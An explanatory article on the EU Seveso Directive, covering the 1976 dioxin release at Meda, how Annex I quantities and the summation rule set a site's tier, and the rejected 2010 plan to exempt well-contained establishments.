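# How the Seveso Directive sets duties by quantity of dangerous substances, and where safety measures count

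## The Seveso Directive and its two tiers of duty

The Seveso Directive is the European Union's law on major accidents involving dangerous chemicals. It applies to sites, such as refineries, chemical works and fuel depots, that hold at least a set quantity of a listed substance. The quantity alone determines whether a site is in the lower or upper tier. Operators in both tiers must prevent accidents. Upper-tier operators have several more duties, the most important of which is to demonstrate to the authorities, in a written safety report, that the necessary precautions are in place. Safety measures such as valves, containment walls, alarms and trained staff do not affect a site's tier, but they matter a great deal when inspectors and planners later judge the site.

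An EU directive binds the member states, and each state writes the requirements into its own law, so a company in Germany, for example, follows the Seveso rules as set out in German law. The current version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is usually called Seveso III, and states have had to apply it since 1 June 2015.

### The accident and the three directives

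The Directive is named after Seveso, a town north of Milan. The ICMESA chemical plant in neighbouring Meda, a subsidiary of the Swiss firm Givaudan, made trichlorophenol for herbicides and bactericides. On Saturday 10 July 1976, the shift ended at 6 a.m. and the plant closed for the weekend with a batch unfinished. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the operating procedures allowed staff either to remove none of the solvent, or to remove all of it and quench the reaction before shutting down. The staff did neither and left the reactor at 158°C with no stirring or active cooling. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, adds that a faster pace of production contributed to the accident.

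About six and a half hours later, a bursting disc gave way. This is a plate that breaks under excess pressure to protect the vessel behind it. *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a case study by HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, puts the time at about 12:37. A dense white cloud poured from a roof vent for about twenty minutes and drifted off the site. It carried TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, which had formed in the heat of the runaway reaction. Estimates of the amount run up to 30 kg, the figure given in *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins*, a European food-safety review.

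The cloud affected about 37,000 residents, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, and 736 of them lived in the most contaminated zone. Around 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease typical of dioxin exposure. *Cancer incidence in the population exposed to dioxin after the "Seveso accident"* describes an excess of blood and lymphatic cancers among people from the two most contaminated zones as the clearest result of 25 years of mortality records. HSE found that the company and the authorities communicated poorly in the first days after the accident, and that much confusion followed about how to handle a release of this kind.

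The European Community, the EU's forerunner, responded six years later with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982). This first law was weak because it relied on annexes that listed the kinds of installation and process it covered, and somebody had to decide what belonged on the list. By 1987 the Council had to amend it to make clear that the list of processes was not exhaustive, in a directive reproduced by the legal database Lexploria.

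The replacement, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), or Seveso II, dropped the list of installations. According to recital 11 in its preamble, naming certain installations while leaving out others with identical hazards "may allow potential sources of major accidents to escape regulation". Under the old list, two plants could hold the same amount of the same chemical, but only the one running a listed process would fall under the law. Seveso II applied to every establishment with enough of a dangerous substance to create a major-accident hazard, whatever the establishment did with it. Annex I gave two columns of quantities. Reaching the first brought an establishment under the directive, and reaching the second added the safety report, the emergency plans and the duty to inform the neighbours.

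The Council made two other additions to the law in 1996. It introduced controls on land use around dangerous sites, because the 1984 disasters at Bhopal in India and in Mexico City had shown the danger of living close to them. It also laid down principles for safety management systems, noting that most of the major accidents reported in the Community came from failures of management or organisation. Seveso III kept this structure in 2012 and adapted Annex I to the EU's new system for classifying chemicals.

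### Hazard, risk and the other defined terms

Article 3 of the current Directive defines three key terms. An *establishment* is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including shared infrastructure. It can contain many *installations*, which are technical units such as a reactor or a tank farm, together with their pipework, private railway sidings and jetties. The tier applies to the whole establishment, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a stock among several tanks on the same site. The *operator* is the person or company that runs or controls the site. National law may extend the term to whoever holds the decisive economic or decision-making power over the site's technical functioning.

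A *dangerous substance* is one that Annex I names individually or covers through a hazard category, such as flammable or acutely toxic substances. It counts whether it is a raw material, product, by-product, residue or intermediate. "Presence" covers both substances the operator expects to hold and those that could foreseeably form when a process goes out of control. The second case closely fits the Seveso accident, where a runaway reaction created TCDD, which ICMESA did not make as a product.

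A *major accident* is a major emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments in an establishment's operation, involves at least one dangerous substance, and leads to serious danger to health or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, inside or outside the establishment. An accident can qualify even if nobody is hurt. The definition applies only to establishments that the Directive covers, so an identical explosion at a site holding just less than the lower quantity is not legally a major accident.

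The two remaining terms are the ones that people most often use interchangeably:

- *Hazard* is the capacity to harm people or the environment that a substance or a physical situation has by its nature.
- *Risk* is the likelihood of a specific effect within a specified period or in specified circumstances.

Chlorine is a toxic gas that industry stores as a liquid under pressure. Its toxicity is a hazard, which stays the same whether or not anything goes wrong. The chance that a chlorine cloud will reach the next street during the coming year is a risk, and it depends on the condition of the valves, the training of the staff, how quickly someone closes a leak, the wind and the distance to the street.

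Suppose two depots hold the same tonnage of chlorine and nothing else. One keeps it in a sealed building with gas detectors and a scrubber, a device that washes escaping gas out of the air, and the other keeps it in an open yard beside a school. Their risks differ enormously, but they are in the same tier because the directive sets tiers by quantity. Article 3 defines a lower-tier establishment as one whose quantities reach the first column of figures in Annex I but not the second, and an upper-tier establishment as one whose quantities reach the second. Where a site holds several substances, a summation rule adds up their shares of those figures. Neither definition includes the likelihood of an accident, the distance to homes or *safeguards*, meaning the technical and organisational measures that make an accident less likely or less harmful.

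In this sense the tier follows hazard, though imperfectly, because hazard is a property of a substance and tonnage is an amount. The qualifying quantities in Annex I differ from substance to substance, so they reflect both how harmful the material is and how much of it is there to escape. The operator of the first depot can leave the upper tier by holding less chlorine, but not by buying a second scrubber.

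A practical reason to set tiers by quantity is that an inspector can check a tonnage against an inventory. A figure for risk comes from a long analysis full of judgements about failure rates and human error, and the operator is best placed to make those judgements look favourable. A tier based on risk would also require that analysis before anyone knew whether the law required one. The drawback of using quantity is that a well-protected site and a badly protected one start with the same paperwork, so the difference between them has to be assessed later under the Directive.

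### What each tier must do

The table sets out the main duties under the present Directive. The *competent authority* is the national or regional body that supervises establishments, and the *major-accident prevention policy* is a written statement of the operator's aims, principles and management responsibilities for preventing major accidents.

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and prove this to the competent authority at any time | Yes | Yes |
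| Notify the authority of the operator, the substances and their quantities, the activity and the surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| Write a major-accident prevention policy and review it at least every five years | Yes; simpler management arrangements may suffice | Yes, with a full safety management system |
| Submit a safety report and review it at least every five years | No | Yes |
| Draw up an internal emergency plan for action on the site | No | Yes; review and test at least every three years |
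| Supply information for an external emergency plan, which public authorities draw up for the area outside | No | Yes; the authority may waive the external plan, with reasons, in view of the safety report |
| Public information | Basic facts permanently available, including online | The same with more detail, plus safety instructions sent unasked to people likely to be affected, at least every five years |
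| Longest interval between site visits by default | Three years | One year |

The default intervals in the last row do not apply if the authority has drawn up an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards at each establishment.

The first duty is the heaviest, and it applies equally to both tiers. Every operator must take "all necessary measures" and bears the burden of proof. The upper tier mostly adds demonstration and preparation, both of which were missing around Meda in July 1976. An upper-tier operator must set out its accident scenarios and safeguards in a document that the authority examines, before construction or operation begins if the establishment is new. The authorities, the emergency services and the neighbours must also know in advance what to do in an accident.

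Several other provisions apply to both tiers. Member states must prohibit the use of any establishment whose measures for preventing and mitigating accidents are seriously deficient. Authorities must identify neighbouring establishments where an accident at one could cause or worsen an accident at another, which the Directive calls a domino effect. Land-use planning rules control where hazardous sites may be located and what may be built beside them. A lower-tier operator does not write a safety report, but it must give the authority enough information about its risks for planning purposes if asked.

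If an operator plans a change that would move its establishment up or down a tier, it must review its notification, its prevention policy and, if it has one, its safety report, and must inform the authority before making the change.

### Which sites the Directive covers

Some activities stay outside the Directive however much dangerous material they involve. The main exclusions are:

- military establishments, installations and storage facilities;
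- hazards from ionising radiation, which means that a nuclear site's radioactive material does not count;
- transport by road, rail, inland waterway, sea or air outside the establishments covered, with the temporary storage directly related to it;
- pipelines outside those establishments, including their pumping stations.

Most mining, offshore oil and gas extraction and landfill sites are also exempt, although onshore underground gas storage is not.

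These exclusions depend on the activity, which is slightly at odds with the reasoning of recital 11. The Directive covers a tank wagon of chlorine on a plant's private siding, as part of an installation, but not the same wagon in a public marshalling yard, where it is in transport. In 1996 the Council of the European Union acknowledged that pipelines too could cause major accidents, asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study the case for separate action, and left member states free to keep their own measures for docks and marshalling yards.

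Within those limits, the Directive applies well beyond the chemical industry. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) counts 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states in 2022, up from 10,836 in the same states in 2018. That is an increase of 223, although the report's text gives 168, which does not match its totals. About 43% were upper-tier and 57% lower-tier, and these shares hardly changed over the period. Germany had 34% of the establishments, followed by France with 11%, Italy with 9% and Spain with 8%. The most common activity was power generation, supply and distribution, at 15%, followed by fuel storage at 11% and wholesale and retail at 9%. A list of installations based on ICMESA might easily have missed many of these sites.

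In July 2026, on the fiftieth anniversary of the accident, the Commission, which proposes and enforces the law, credited the Directive with a significant reduction in the risk of major accidents, as Magenta reported. But it also said that "risks persist", in a statement quoted in AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*, and pointed to the 2019 fire at the Lubrizol site in Rouen and the 2021 explosion in Leverkusen. It promised to keep the framework fit for changing industrial, environmental and security conditions.

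National law still falls short of the Directive in places. On 1 October 2026 the Commission announced that it was referring Finland to the EU's Court of Justice over its rules on inspections and public access to information, among other points, according to The Brussels Times' *EU countries face court over landfill waste, accidents, and dolphins* (2026). It referred Poland in November. *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026), from CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre at a Spanish university, reports that the Commission found gaps in Poland's rules on the content and public availability of safety reports, emergency plans, land-use planning, and what authorities must do after a major accident. Poland promised to correct them after a formal warning in December 2024, but has yet to amend its law, more than eleven years after the Directive's deadline.

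## Calculating the tier of a chlorine depot

An operator finds its tier by comparing its stocks with the qualifying quantities in Annex I and, if it holds several substances, adding up the results.

A hypothetical depot supplies chemicals to water companies and factories. At its fullest, it holds 8 tonnes of chlorine, 30 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia (water-free ammonia, a gas liquefied for storage) and 20 tonnes of a toxic liquid that Annex I does not name.

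### Named substances and hazard categories

Annex I has two parts. Part 2 has 48 entries for named substances or groups of substances. Part 1 covers other dangerous substances by hazard category, in four sections: health hazards (H), physical hazards such as fire and explosion (P), environmental hazards (E), and a few other hazards (O). The hazards in section O all involve dangerous reactions with water.

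The depot's unnamed liquid belongs to category H2, which covers substances in the second-highest grade of acute toxicity and those in the third-highest that are toxic to inhale. For this category, the lower tier begins at 50 tonnes and the upper tier at 200.

Where a substance has its own entry in Part 2, the operator uses those figures instead of the ones for its category. Chlorine is toxic enough for H2, but its own entry sets much stricter figures of 10 and 25 tonnes. Ammonia's figures, 50 and 200 tonnes, are the same as the category's. A named entry can also be more lenient, as with methanol, which is toxic too but has figures of 500 and 5,000 tonnes.

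A few very dangerous substances have only an upper-tier threshold. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, it is 150 kg. An operator that reaches such a threshold takes on all the upper-tier duties at once, according to the European Commission's *Directive 2012/18/EC* (2016), a set of questions and answers about the Directive drafted with help from national experts. Several answers changed in a later edition, the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). Neither edition is binding or states an official position of the Commission, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Directive.

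### Adding up the stocks

None of the depot's three stocks reaches its own lower-tier figure. If the operator only had to compare them one at a time, the depot would fall outside the Directive, although it holds 58 tonnes of toxic material. The summation rule in Note 4 to Annex I closes this gap. The operator divides each quantity *q* by the qualifying quantity *Q* for that substance and adds the fractions:

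*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + *q*₃/*Q*₃ + …

The operator does the calculation once with the lower-tier figures and once with the upper-tier figures. A total of 1 or more brings the site into the tier whose figures were used.

| Substance | Stock | Lower-tier figure | Share | Upper-tier figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 8 t | 10 t | 0.80 | 25 t | 0.32 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 30 t | 50 t | 0.60 | 200 t | 0.15 |
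| Unnamed H2 liquid | 20 t | 50 t | 0.40 | 200 t | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | | **1.80** | | **0.57** |

The depot is therefore a lower-tier establishment. It would remain one even if the operator removed all the chlorine, because the ammonia and toxic liquid, as fractions of their thresholds, add up to exactly 1.

The operator now raises its chlorine stock to 20 tonnes. Chlorine's share of the upper-tier figure becomes 20/25, or 0.80, and the total becomes 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1.05. The depot moves into the upper tier, although again no single substance has reached its own upper-tier figure. With the other two stocks unchanged, the depot enters the upper tier at 18.75 tonnes of chlorine.

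The operator then spends heavily on a scrubber, shut-off valves that close automatically when a detector finds a leak, and a second containment wall around the tanks. The total is still 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1.05. Each fraction is the tonnage on the site divided by a figure fixed by law, so the calculation does not account for safety equipment. The scrubber might even add a little to the depot's environmental total, since its caustic soda turns into sodium hypochlorite as it absorbs chlorine, and Annex I covers many hypochlorite solutions because they are toxic to aquatic life.

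The directive lists shut-off valves, water sprays and emergency catch pots (vessels that collect a spill) in a different annex, Annex II, among the things an upper-tier operator must describe in its safety report. A smaller stock would return the depot to the lower tier. Giving up the toxic liquid, for example, would bring the total down to 0.95.

### Separate sums for health, fire and the environment

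The totals so far are for health hazards. Note 4 requires the operator to do the same calculation separately for physical hazards and for environmental hazards. A site is in a tier if any of its three sums reaches 1 for that tier.

Many chemicals are dangerous in more than one way, so the operator must first look up every classification of each substance under the EU's regulation on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals (CLP). Chlorine and ammonia are both toxic to inhale and very toxic to aquatic life. Chlorine is also an oxidising gas, meaning it helps other materials burn, and ammonia is a flammable gas. Both therefore go into all three sums. If the unnamed liquid has no relevant classification besides its toxicity, it goes only into the health sum.

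| Sum | Lower tier, 8 t chlorine | Upper tier, 8 t chlorine | Upper tier, 20 t chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.80 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Physical | 1.40 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Environmental | 1.40 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Only the health sum puts the enlarged depot in the upper tier. An operator that classified chlorine and ammonia as fire and pollution hazards but overlooked their toxicity would wrongly conclude that it did not need to write a safety report.

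A named substance keeps its own figures in all three sums, so chlorine's 10 and 25 tonnes apply even in the environmental one. An unnamed substance with several classifications takes the lowest figure that applies within each group of hazards. The guidance illustrates the method with a site that holds chlorine, other toxic substances and substances that are very toxic to aquatic life. In 2016, the European Commission printed the upper-tier figure of 200 tonnes as the divisor for the aquatic substances in a lower-tier calculation. The Seveso Expert Group corrected it to 100 tonnes in 2018. The error could change the result. For example, a site with 5 tonnes of chlorine and 60 tonnes of the aquatic substances has a lower-tier environmental sum of 1.1 with the right divisor and 0.8 with the wrong one.

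Both editions also cover an operator that holds 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide, two named substances each with a lower-tier figure of 5 tonnes. The operator must divide each quantity by 5 tonnes and add the results, which gives 1.6. The O categories are an exception. According to the 2016 answers, an operator adds substances only within each O category, because the hazards are fundamentally different. The 2018 edition omits that answer.

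### What counts as present

The quantity in each fraction is the largest amount that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time, not the annual average. If the depot held 8 tonnes of chlorine for most of the year and 20 tonnes for two weeks each summer, the operator would have to use 20 tonnes. When asked about sites that exceed a threshold for less than six months, the European Commission answered that the Directive has no exemption for short periods. It also suggested that operators whose stocks temporarily fall below a threshold may prefer to keep complying, so that they do not have to resubmit their notifications and safety reports.

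Anticipated stocks count as well as actual ones, so the operator must get the notification and any safety report to the authority a reasonable time before the summer delivery. Smaller increases can also require notice. The guidance suggests that a 10% rise in a substance's quantity may often be significant enough to report, and that a smaller rise may be enough at a site with a very large stock.

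Countries differ in how they set the maximum. In an answer about flammable liquids, the Seveso Expert Group accepted that countries may use anticipated quantities, the capacity of the equipment or the quantity in the permit. The choice could decide the depot's tier. If its chlorine tank can hold 20 tonnes but the operator never plans to keep more than 8, the depot is lower-tier where the authority uses anticipated quantities and upper-tier where it uses capacity.

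Operators have also tried to leave out goods that are only passing through. In one example in the 2018 guidance, a warehouse always contains 20 tonnes of substances in the highest grade of acute toxicity, and its operator claims that 16 tonnes are in transit and so covered by the exemption for transport. The qualifying quantities for this category are 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 tonnes for the upper tier. If the claim succeeded, only 4 tonnes would count, and the warehouse would move from the upper tier to outside the Directive. The group rejected the claim because the exemption is for short stops outside establishments and a warehouse exists to store things. At airports, the group similarly counts the kerosene in the tanks and distribution network but not the kerosene in parked aircraft.

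An operator must also count as present any substance that could foreseeably form in an accident, if the amount would reach a qualifying quantity. These substances are harder to assess. For dioxins such as TCDD, the poison released at Seveso, the only qualifying quantity is the upper-tier one, 1 kg. The highest estimate of the 1976 release is 30 kg. A plant where a runaway reaction could foreseeably produce 1 kg of TCDD would be in the upper tier today, even if its operator never intended to make any.

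This part of the calculation requires a judgement about what might go wrong, so it is closer to a risk assessment than weighing a tank is. The wording still leaves little room to count safeguards. The operator has to start from a loss of control and work out what would form, so a cooling system meant to prevent that loss is not relevant to this step.

### The 2% rule

Under Note 3, operators leave out of the total any stock that is no more than 2% of the relevant qualifying quantity, if it is located where it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, the limit is 200 kg in the lower-tier calculation and 500 kg in the upper-tier one.

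Leaving out a small isolated stock can decide the tier in a marginal case. If the depot keeps 18.6 tonnes of chlorine in its main tank and 0.3 tonnes in cylinders in a remote pump house, its upper-tier health sum is 1.006 with the cylinders included. Without them it is 0.994, and the depot stays in the lower tier. If the operator stored the same cylinders against the ammonia tank, where a failure could set off a much larger release, it would have to count them. The Seveso Expert Group confirms that an operator may leave out a small isolated stock even if it holds far more of the same substance elsewhere.

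The operator applies the 2% test separately to each hazard. A substance the Directive does not name might be in category H2, which has a lower-tier figure of 50 tonnes, and also be very toxic to aquatic life, which has a lower-tier figure of 100 tonnes. A suitably isolated stock of 1.5 tonnes is 3% of the first figure and 1.5% of the second, so it counts towards the health sum but not the environmental one.

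This exemption comes closer than any other rule in Annex I to rewarding good practice, since keeping cylinders away from a large tank is a sensible precaution. But it covers only small stocks that could not start an accident elsewhere at the depot from where they stand. Fitting gas detectors to the cylinders beside the ammonia tank would not exempt them, because their location would not change. The exemption also applies only to the tier calculation. If the depot is upper-tier for other reasons, its safety report must still mention the remote cylinders and explain why they present no major-accident hazard.

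### Flammable liquids and their temperature

For most substances, the operator needs to know only what it holds and how much. Flammable liquids are different because their three categories in Annex I depend partly on how the operator stores or uses them. Petrol, diesel and similar fuels have their own named entry. The CLP Regulation grades other flammable liquids from 1, the most flammable, to 3.

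| Category | Main contents | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5a | Grade 1 liquids; grade 2 or 3 liquids kept above their boiling point | 10 t | 50 t |
| P5b | Grade 2 or 3 liquids under conditions, such as high pressure or temperature, that may create major-accident hazards | 50 t | 200 t |
| P5c | All other grade 2 or 3 liquids | 5,000 t | 50,000 t |

Heating a solvent past its boiling point under pressure can therefore make it count 500 times as heavily towards the lower tier and 1,000 times as heavily towards the upper tier. It counts for more because a hot liquid under pressure turns rapidly to vapour when its vessel breaks, and the vapour can spread and ignite, whereas a cold liquid mostly stays in a pool.

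An operator often has one liquid in several conditions at once. In an example with 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes at raised temperature and pressure, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point, the Seveso Expert Group advises treating the three quantities as different substances. The lower-tier sum is then 5,000/5,000 + 10/50 + 5/10 = 1.7, and the upper-tier sum is 0.25, so the site is lower-tier. If the operator had to put the whole stock in P5a because of the 5 tonnes above boiling point, the upper-tier sum would be about 100. Where conditions fluctuate, the group recommends assuming the worst ones.

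The group justifies this approach by referring to the "actual risk" of each situation, but it uses "risk" loosely. Heat and pressure are part of the hazard in the Directive's sense, because they make the liquid more dangerous whether or not an accident is likely. An operator can therefore move the liquid into a more lenient category by redesigning the process to run cooler, but not by keeping it hot and adding a relief valve or a sprinkler system.

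Annex I's thresholds for the gases at the depot do not depend on how the gases are stored, unlike its thresholds for flammable liquids. A named gas keeps its own thresholds even when the operator stores it as a liquid above its boiling point. Thirty tonnes of ammonia count the same in a refrigerated tank as in a pressurised one, although ammonia under pressure would escape much faster. Tonnage is therefore a cruder guide to the hazard for these gases than for flammable liquids.

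### When the classification changes

A site can also change tier while its stocks stay the same. Annex I relies on the CLP classifications, so if regulators decide that a chemical is more toxic than they previously thought, it can move into a category with lower thresholds. The Commission regularly updates the EU's common list of classifications on the advice of the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Ineris, the French institute for industrial risks, works out what each update means for Seveso sites.

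ATP 23, an amendment to the CLP Regulation, applies from 1 February 2027. Duffort (2026), in *Modifications introduites par l'ATP 23 du CLP concernant la classification des substances*, found that among the ten existing entries it revises, three substances get lower qualifying quantities, one enters the Directive's scope (the herbicide clopyralid) and one leaves it (tetraphosphorus trisulphide). Eight substances new to the common list, including ozone, also have hazards that the Directive covers.

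The largest of these changes is for isophorone diisocyanate, an ingredient of polyurethane coatings. It moves from category 3 to category 1 for acute toxicity, and its lower- and upper-tier thresholds fall from 50 and 200 tonnes to 5 and 20. Suppose the unnamed liquid at the invented depot is isophorone diisocyanate, and the depot again holds 8 tonnes of chlorine. The 20 tonnes of liquid currently contribute 0.10 to an upper-tier health sum of 0.57. From February 2027 they will contribute 1.00, which will raise the sum to 1.47 and put the depot in the upper tier.

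The Directive gives operators more time in this situation than when they change their own stocks. They have one year to send a notification and draw up a prevention policy, and two years to send a safety report. Duffort points out that operators must use a product's safety data sheet to determine their thresholds, since suppliers may identify hazards beyond those in the common list and record them there.

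An earlier update, which took effect on 1 September 2025, brought solid lead into the Directive's scope. *Modifications introduites par l'ATP 21 du CLP concernant la classification des substances* (Troise, 2024) lists lead as the only substance newly covered among 24 revised entries, while four others received lower thresholds. The change also affects businesses that may not think of themselves as holding lead. According to the *Guidance Note on Lead Environmental Classification* (Tormo, 2024), written for the aluminium industry, an alloy with at least 2.5% lead has lower- and upper-tier thresholds of 100 and 200 tonnes, and one with at least 0.25% has thresholds of 200 and 500 tonnes. The operator must count the full weight of the alloy, so a warehouse with 200 tonnes of metal containing 2.5% lead is an upper-tier establishment even though it holds only 5 tonnes of lead.

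Stacks of metal are unlikely to cause a major accident, so this result shows how much the tier can differ from the actual danger. A company can contest the classification by testing how much metal the alloy releases into water. If the test shows a lower hazard, the alloy moves to a more lenient category or out of scope. This is consistent with the rest of Annex I because the test measures a property of the material, which a better warehouse roof would not change.

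Dilution works in a similar way. In 2016 the European Commission advised operators to treat any solution with at least 10% methanol as if it were methanol. In 2018 it replaced the fixed percentage with a general test, so that a mixture stops counting as the pure substance once it no longer has the same hazard classifications.

A new classification matters for the tier only if it concerns a hazard that Annex I covers. Classifying lithium salts as toxic to reproduction, for example, would not in itself bring a lithium store under the Directive, because Annex I does not cover that hazard, as Troise notes in connection with boron compounds. ECHA's risk committee has held to its opinion that three lithium salts belong in the highest category of substances toxic to reproduction, according to the trade site ChemRadar. Battery makers objected in EUROBAT's *Joint industry statement on harmonized classification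 and labelling* that this would obstruct the EU's plans for a battery industry.

Battery factories can still come under the Directive because of their other materials. AISV (2021), a working group of German plant safety authorities, examined the manufacture of cathode materials, which form the positive side of a battery cell. It rated the safety standard of two production lines as very high because of the measures in place, but concluded that plants making or recovering these materials very probably reach at least the lower threshold of the German major-accident rules.

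## The rejected 2010 plan to exempt well-contained sites

A warehouse full of lead alloy can be an upper-tier establishment even though a major accident there is hard to imagine. Seveso II let operators in this kind of position write a shorter safety report. In 2010 the European Commission proposed a much larger concession, which would have allowed a member state to free an individual site from almost all its duties if the packaging, containment, location or quantity of its substances made a major accident impossible. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the plan before they adopted Seveso III in 2012.

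### The concession in Seveso II

Under Article 9(6) of the 1996 directive, if an operator satisfied the competent authority that particular substances on its site were "in a state incapable of creating a major-accident hazard", the member state could let the operator limit its safety report to the remaining hazards. The Council of the European Union also required each state to send the Commission a list of the sites concerned, with reasons.

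The criteria followed two years later, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 June 1998 on harmonised criteria for dispensations* (1998). An operator had to meet at least one of four:

- **Physical form.** The substance is a solid, and no release that could create a major-accident hazard is possible in normal conditions or in any abnormal ones that people can reasonably foresee.
- **Containment and quantity.** The packaging or containment, together with the amounts involved, means that the largest release possible "under any circumstances" could not create such a hazard.
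- **Location and quantity.** The amounts are small enough, and far enough from other dangerous substances, that they can neither cause a major accident nor set one off elsewhere.
- **Classification.** The substance counts as dangerous only because of its general hazard category, but cannot in fact create a major-accident hazard.

The third criterion resembles the 2% rule in the tier calculation but has no fixed percentage. The second allows containment to count, but the words "under any circumstances" make it very hard to meet. The enlarged chlorine depot, for example, has 20 tonnes in its main tank. However good the depot's scrubber is, the tank could split while the scrubber is out of order, so the largest possible release is still 20 tonnes. Packaging that divides a substance into many small, separate parcels is more likely to meet the criterion, because it limits how much can escape at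 once. The criterion is therefore easier to meet with measures that limit the size of a release than with measures that make a release less likely.

A site that met one of the criteria stayed in the upper tier. The Commission noted in the preamble that the criteria did not affect the qualifying quantities. The operator could submit a shorter safety report, but it still had to prepare for emergencies, and the authority still had to inspect the site.

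### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) was mainly a technical update. The Directive's Annex I still referred to the EU's old system for classifying chemicals, which the CLP Regulation was replacing. The old categories "toxic" and "very toxic" had no exact equivalents among CLP's grades of acute toxicity, which also distinguish between swallowing, inhaling and absorbing a substance through the skin. Whichever CLP categories the Commission chose, the Directive could cover some harmless substances and miss some dangerous ones.

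The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Paper Impact Assessment* (2010) pointed out that the problem would also recur, because REACH, the EU's system for registering chemicals, would keep producing new data that led to more reclassifications. The Commission wanted a way to correct the results without rewriting the law each time.

Article 4 of the 2010 proposal had two kinds of exemption. Under paragraph 1, the Commission could exclude a substance throughout the EU if its physical form, properties, classification, concentration or "generic packaging" made it incapable of creating a major-accident hazard. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by a law and that Parliament or the Council can block. Member states could suggest substances to exclude.

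Paragraph 3 would have let a member state exempt an individual establishment from Articles 7 to 19 if the operator showed the competent authority that, because of conditions there, its substances could not create a major-accident hazard. The proposal's examples of such conditions were the nature of the packaging and containment, and the location and quantities of the substances.

Articles 7 to 19 made up most of the law. They covered the prevention policy, the safety report, emergency plans, domino effects, land-use planning, public information and inspections. They also included the power to close a seriously deficient site and the operator's duty to report a major accident. The only substantive obligations left to an exempt operator would have been to take all necessary measures to prevent accidents (Article 5) and to notify the authority of its substances and quantities (Article 6).

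Exempting a site would have left a gap in enforcement. Article 5 requires an operator to prove at any time, "in particular" for inspections, that it has taken the necessary measures, but the Directive's inspection rules would no longer have applied to the site. Suppose an authority exempted a storage site because its drums were sound, and the drums later rusted. The operator would have had to report to the authority a significant change in the quantity or physical form of its stock, or a modification with significant repercussions for safety, but gradual corrosion does not easily fit either description. The proposal set no expiry date for an exemption and no interval for reviewing one. The only recurring check was a list of exempt sites, with reasons, which the Commission would forward once a year to a forum of national authorities "for information".

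Lawmakers also could not see how strict the test would be, because the annex reserved for the criteria was empty. The Commission said it would base them on its 1998 decision, but planned to adopt them by delegated act by 30 June 2013, after the law had passed. It had written the 1998 criteria to decide when a site could shorten its safety report. Under the plan, they would have become the basis for exempting a site from the report and nearly all its other duties.

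In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission nevertheless wrote that it would still base controls on the quantities present. This was true of the definitions of the two tiers, which the proposal did not change. An exempt site with enough chlorine would still have been classed as an upper-tier establishment, but it would have had fewer duties than an ordinary lower-tier one.

### From Parliament's committee to the final text

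The proposal went first to Parliament's environment committee, where János Áder, a Hungarian member of the centre-right EPP group, was responsible for the draft report. In June 2011 Carl Schlyter, who followed the file for the Greens, signed an amendment to delete paragraph 3. Parltrack's *Activities of Carl SCHLYTER related to 2010/0377(COD)* reproduces the amendment but gives no justification for it. He did not try to delete paragraph 1, and another of his amendments would have let the Commission keep the power to list exempt substances. He therefore objected to exemptions for sites but was willing to accept them for substances.

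The committee instead chose to narrow paragraph 3. Its report, adopted that October, limited the exemption to the safety report and its revision, the emergency plans, and the additional information that upper-tier sites must give the public (European Parliament, 2011). The committee reasoned that "the level of protection should not decrease", so every site should keep at least the lower-tier requirements.

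The table shows how an upper-tier site that passed the test would have fared under each version.

| Duty or control | Seveso II, 1996 | Commission, 2010 | Committee, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to prevent accidents, and notification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Major-accident prevention policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety report | Shortened | No | No |
| Emergency plans | Yes | No | No |
| Land-use planning | Yes | No | Yes |
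| Inspections | Yes | No | Yes |

The committee's version is the closest the EU came to letting containment lower a site's tier. A well-contained upper-tier site would have had roughly the duties of a lower-tier one. It would still have had the more frequent inspections required for upper-tier sites, because the committee left the inspection rules in place.

The committee also objected to leaving the criteria for later. It called the empty annex "not acceptable", since the criteria would determine the scope of the exemptions, and filled it with the four criteria from 1998. It did not oppose exemptions in principle. In one amendment, it asked for assessments to start quickly after a substance's classification changed, to spare operators and authorities unnecessary work, and in the justification it described the Article 4 mechanism as "positive".

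The Commission and the committee also disagreed about how well the existing law was working. The Commission calculated that the frequency of major accidents had fallen by about 20% between 2000 and 2008, from more than 10 per 1,000 establishments in the first three-year reporting period to about 8 in the last. The committee replied that the number of accidents had stayed at about 30 a year, which it considered too many. Both figures can be right if the number of establishments was growing. But a falling rate suggests that the law can allow some flexibility, while a constant number of accidents is a reason to tighten it.

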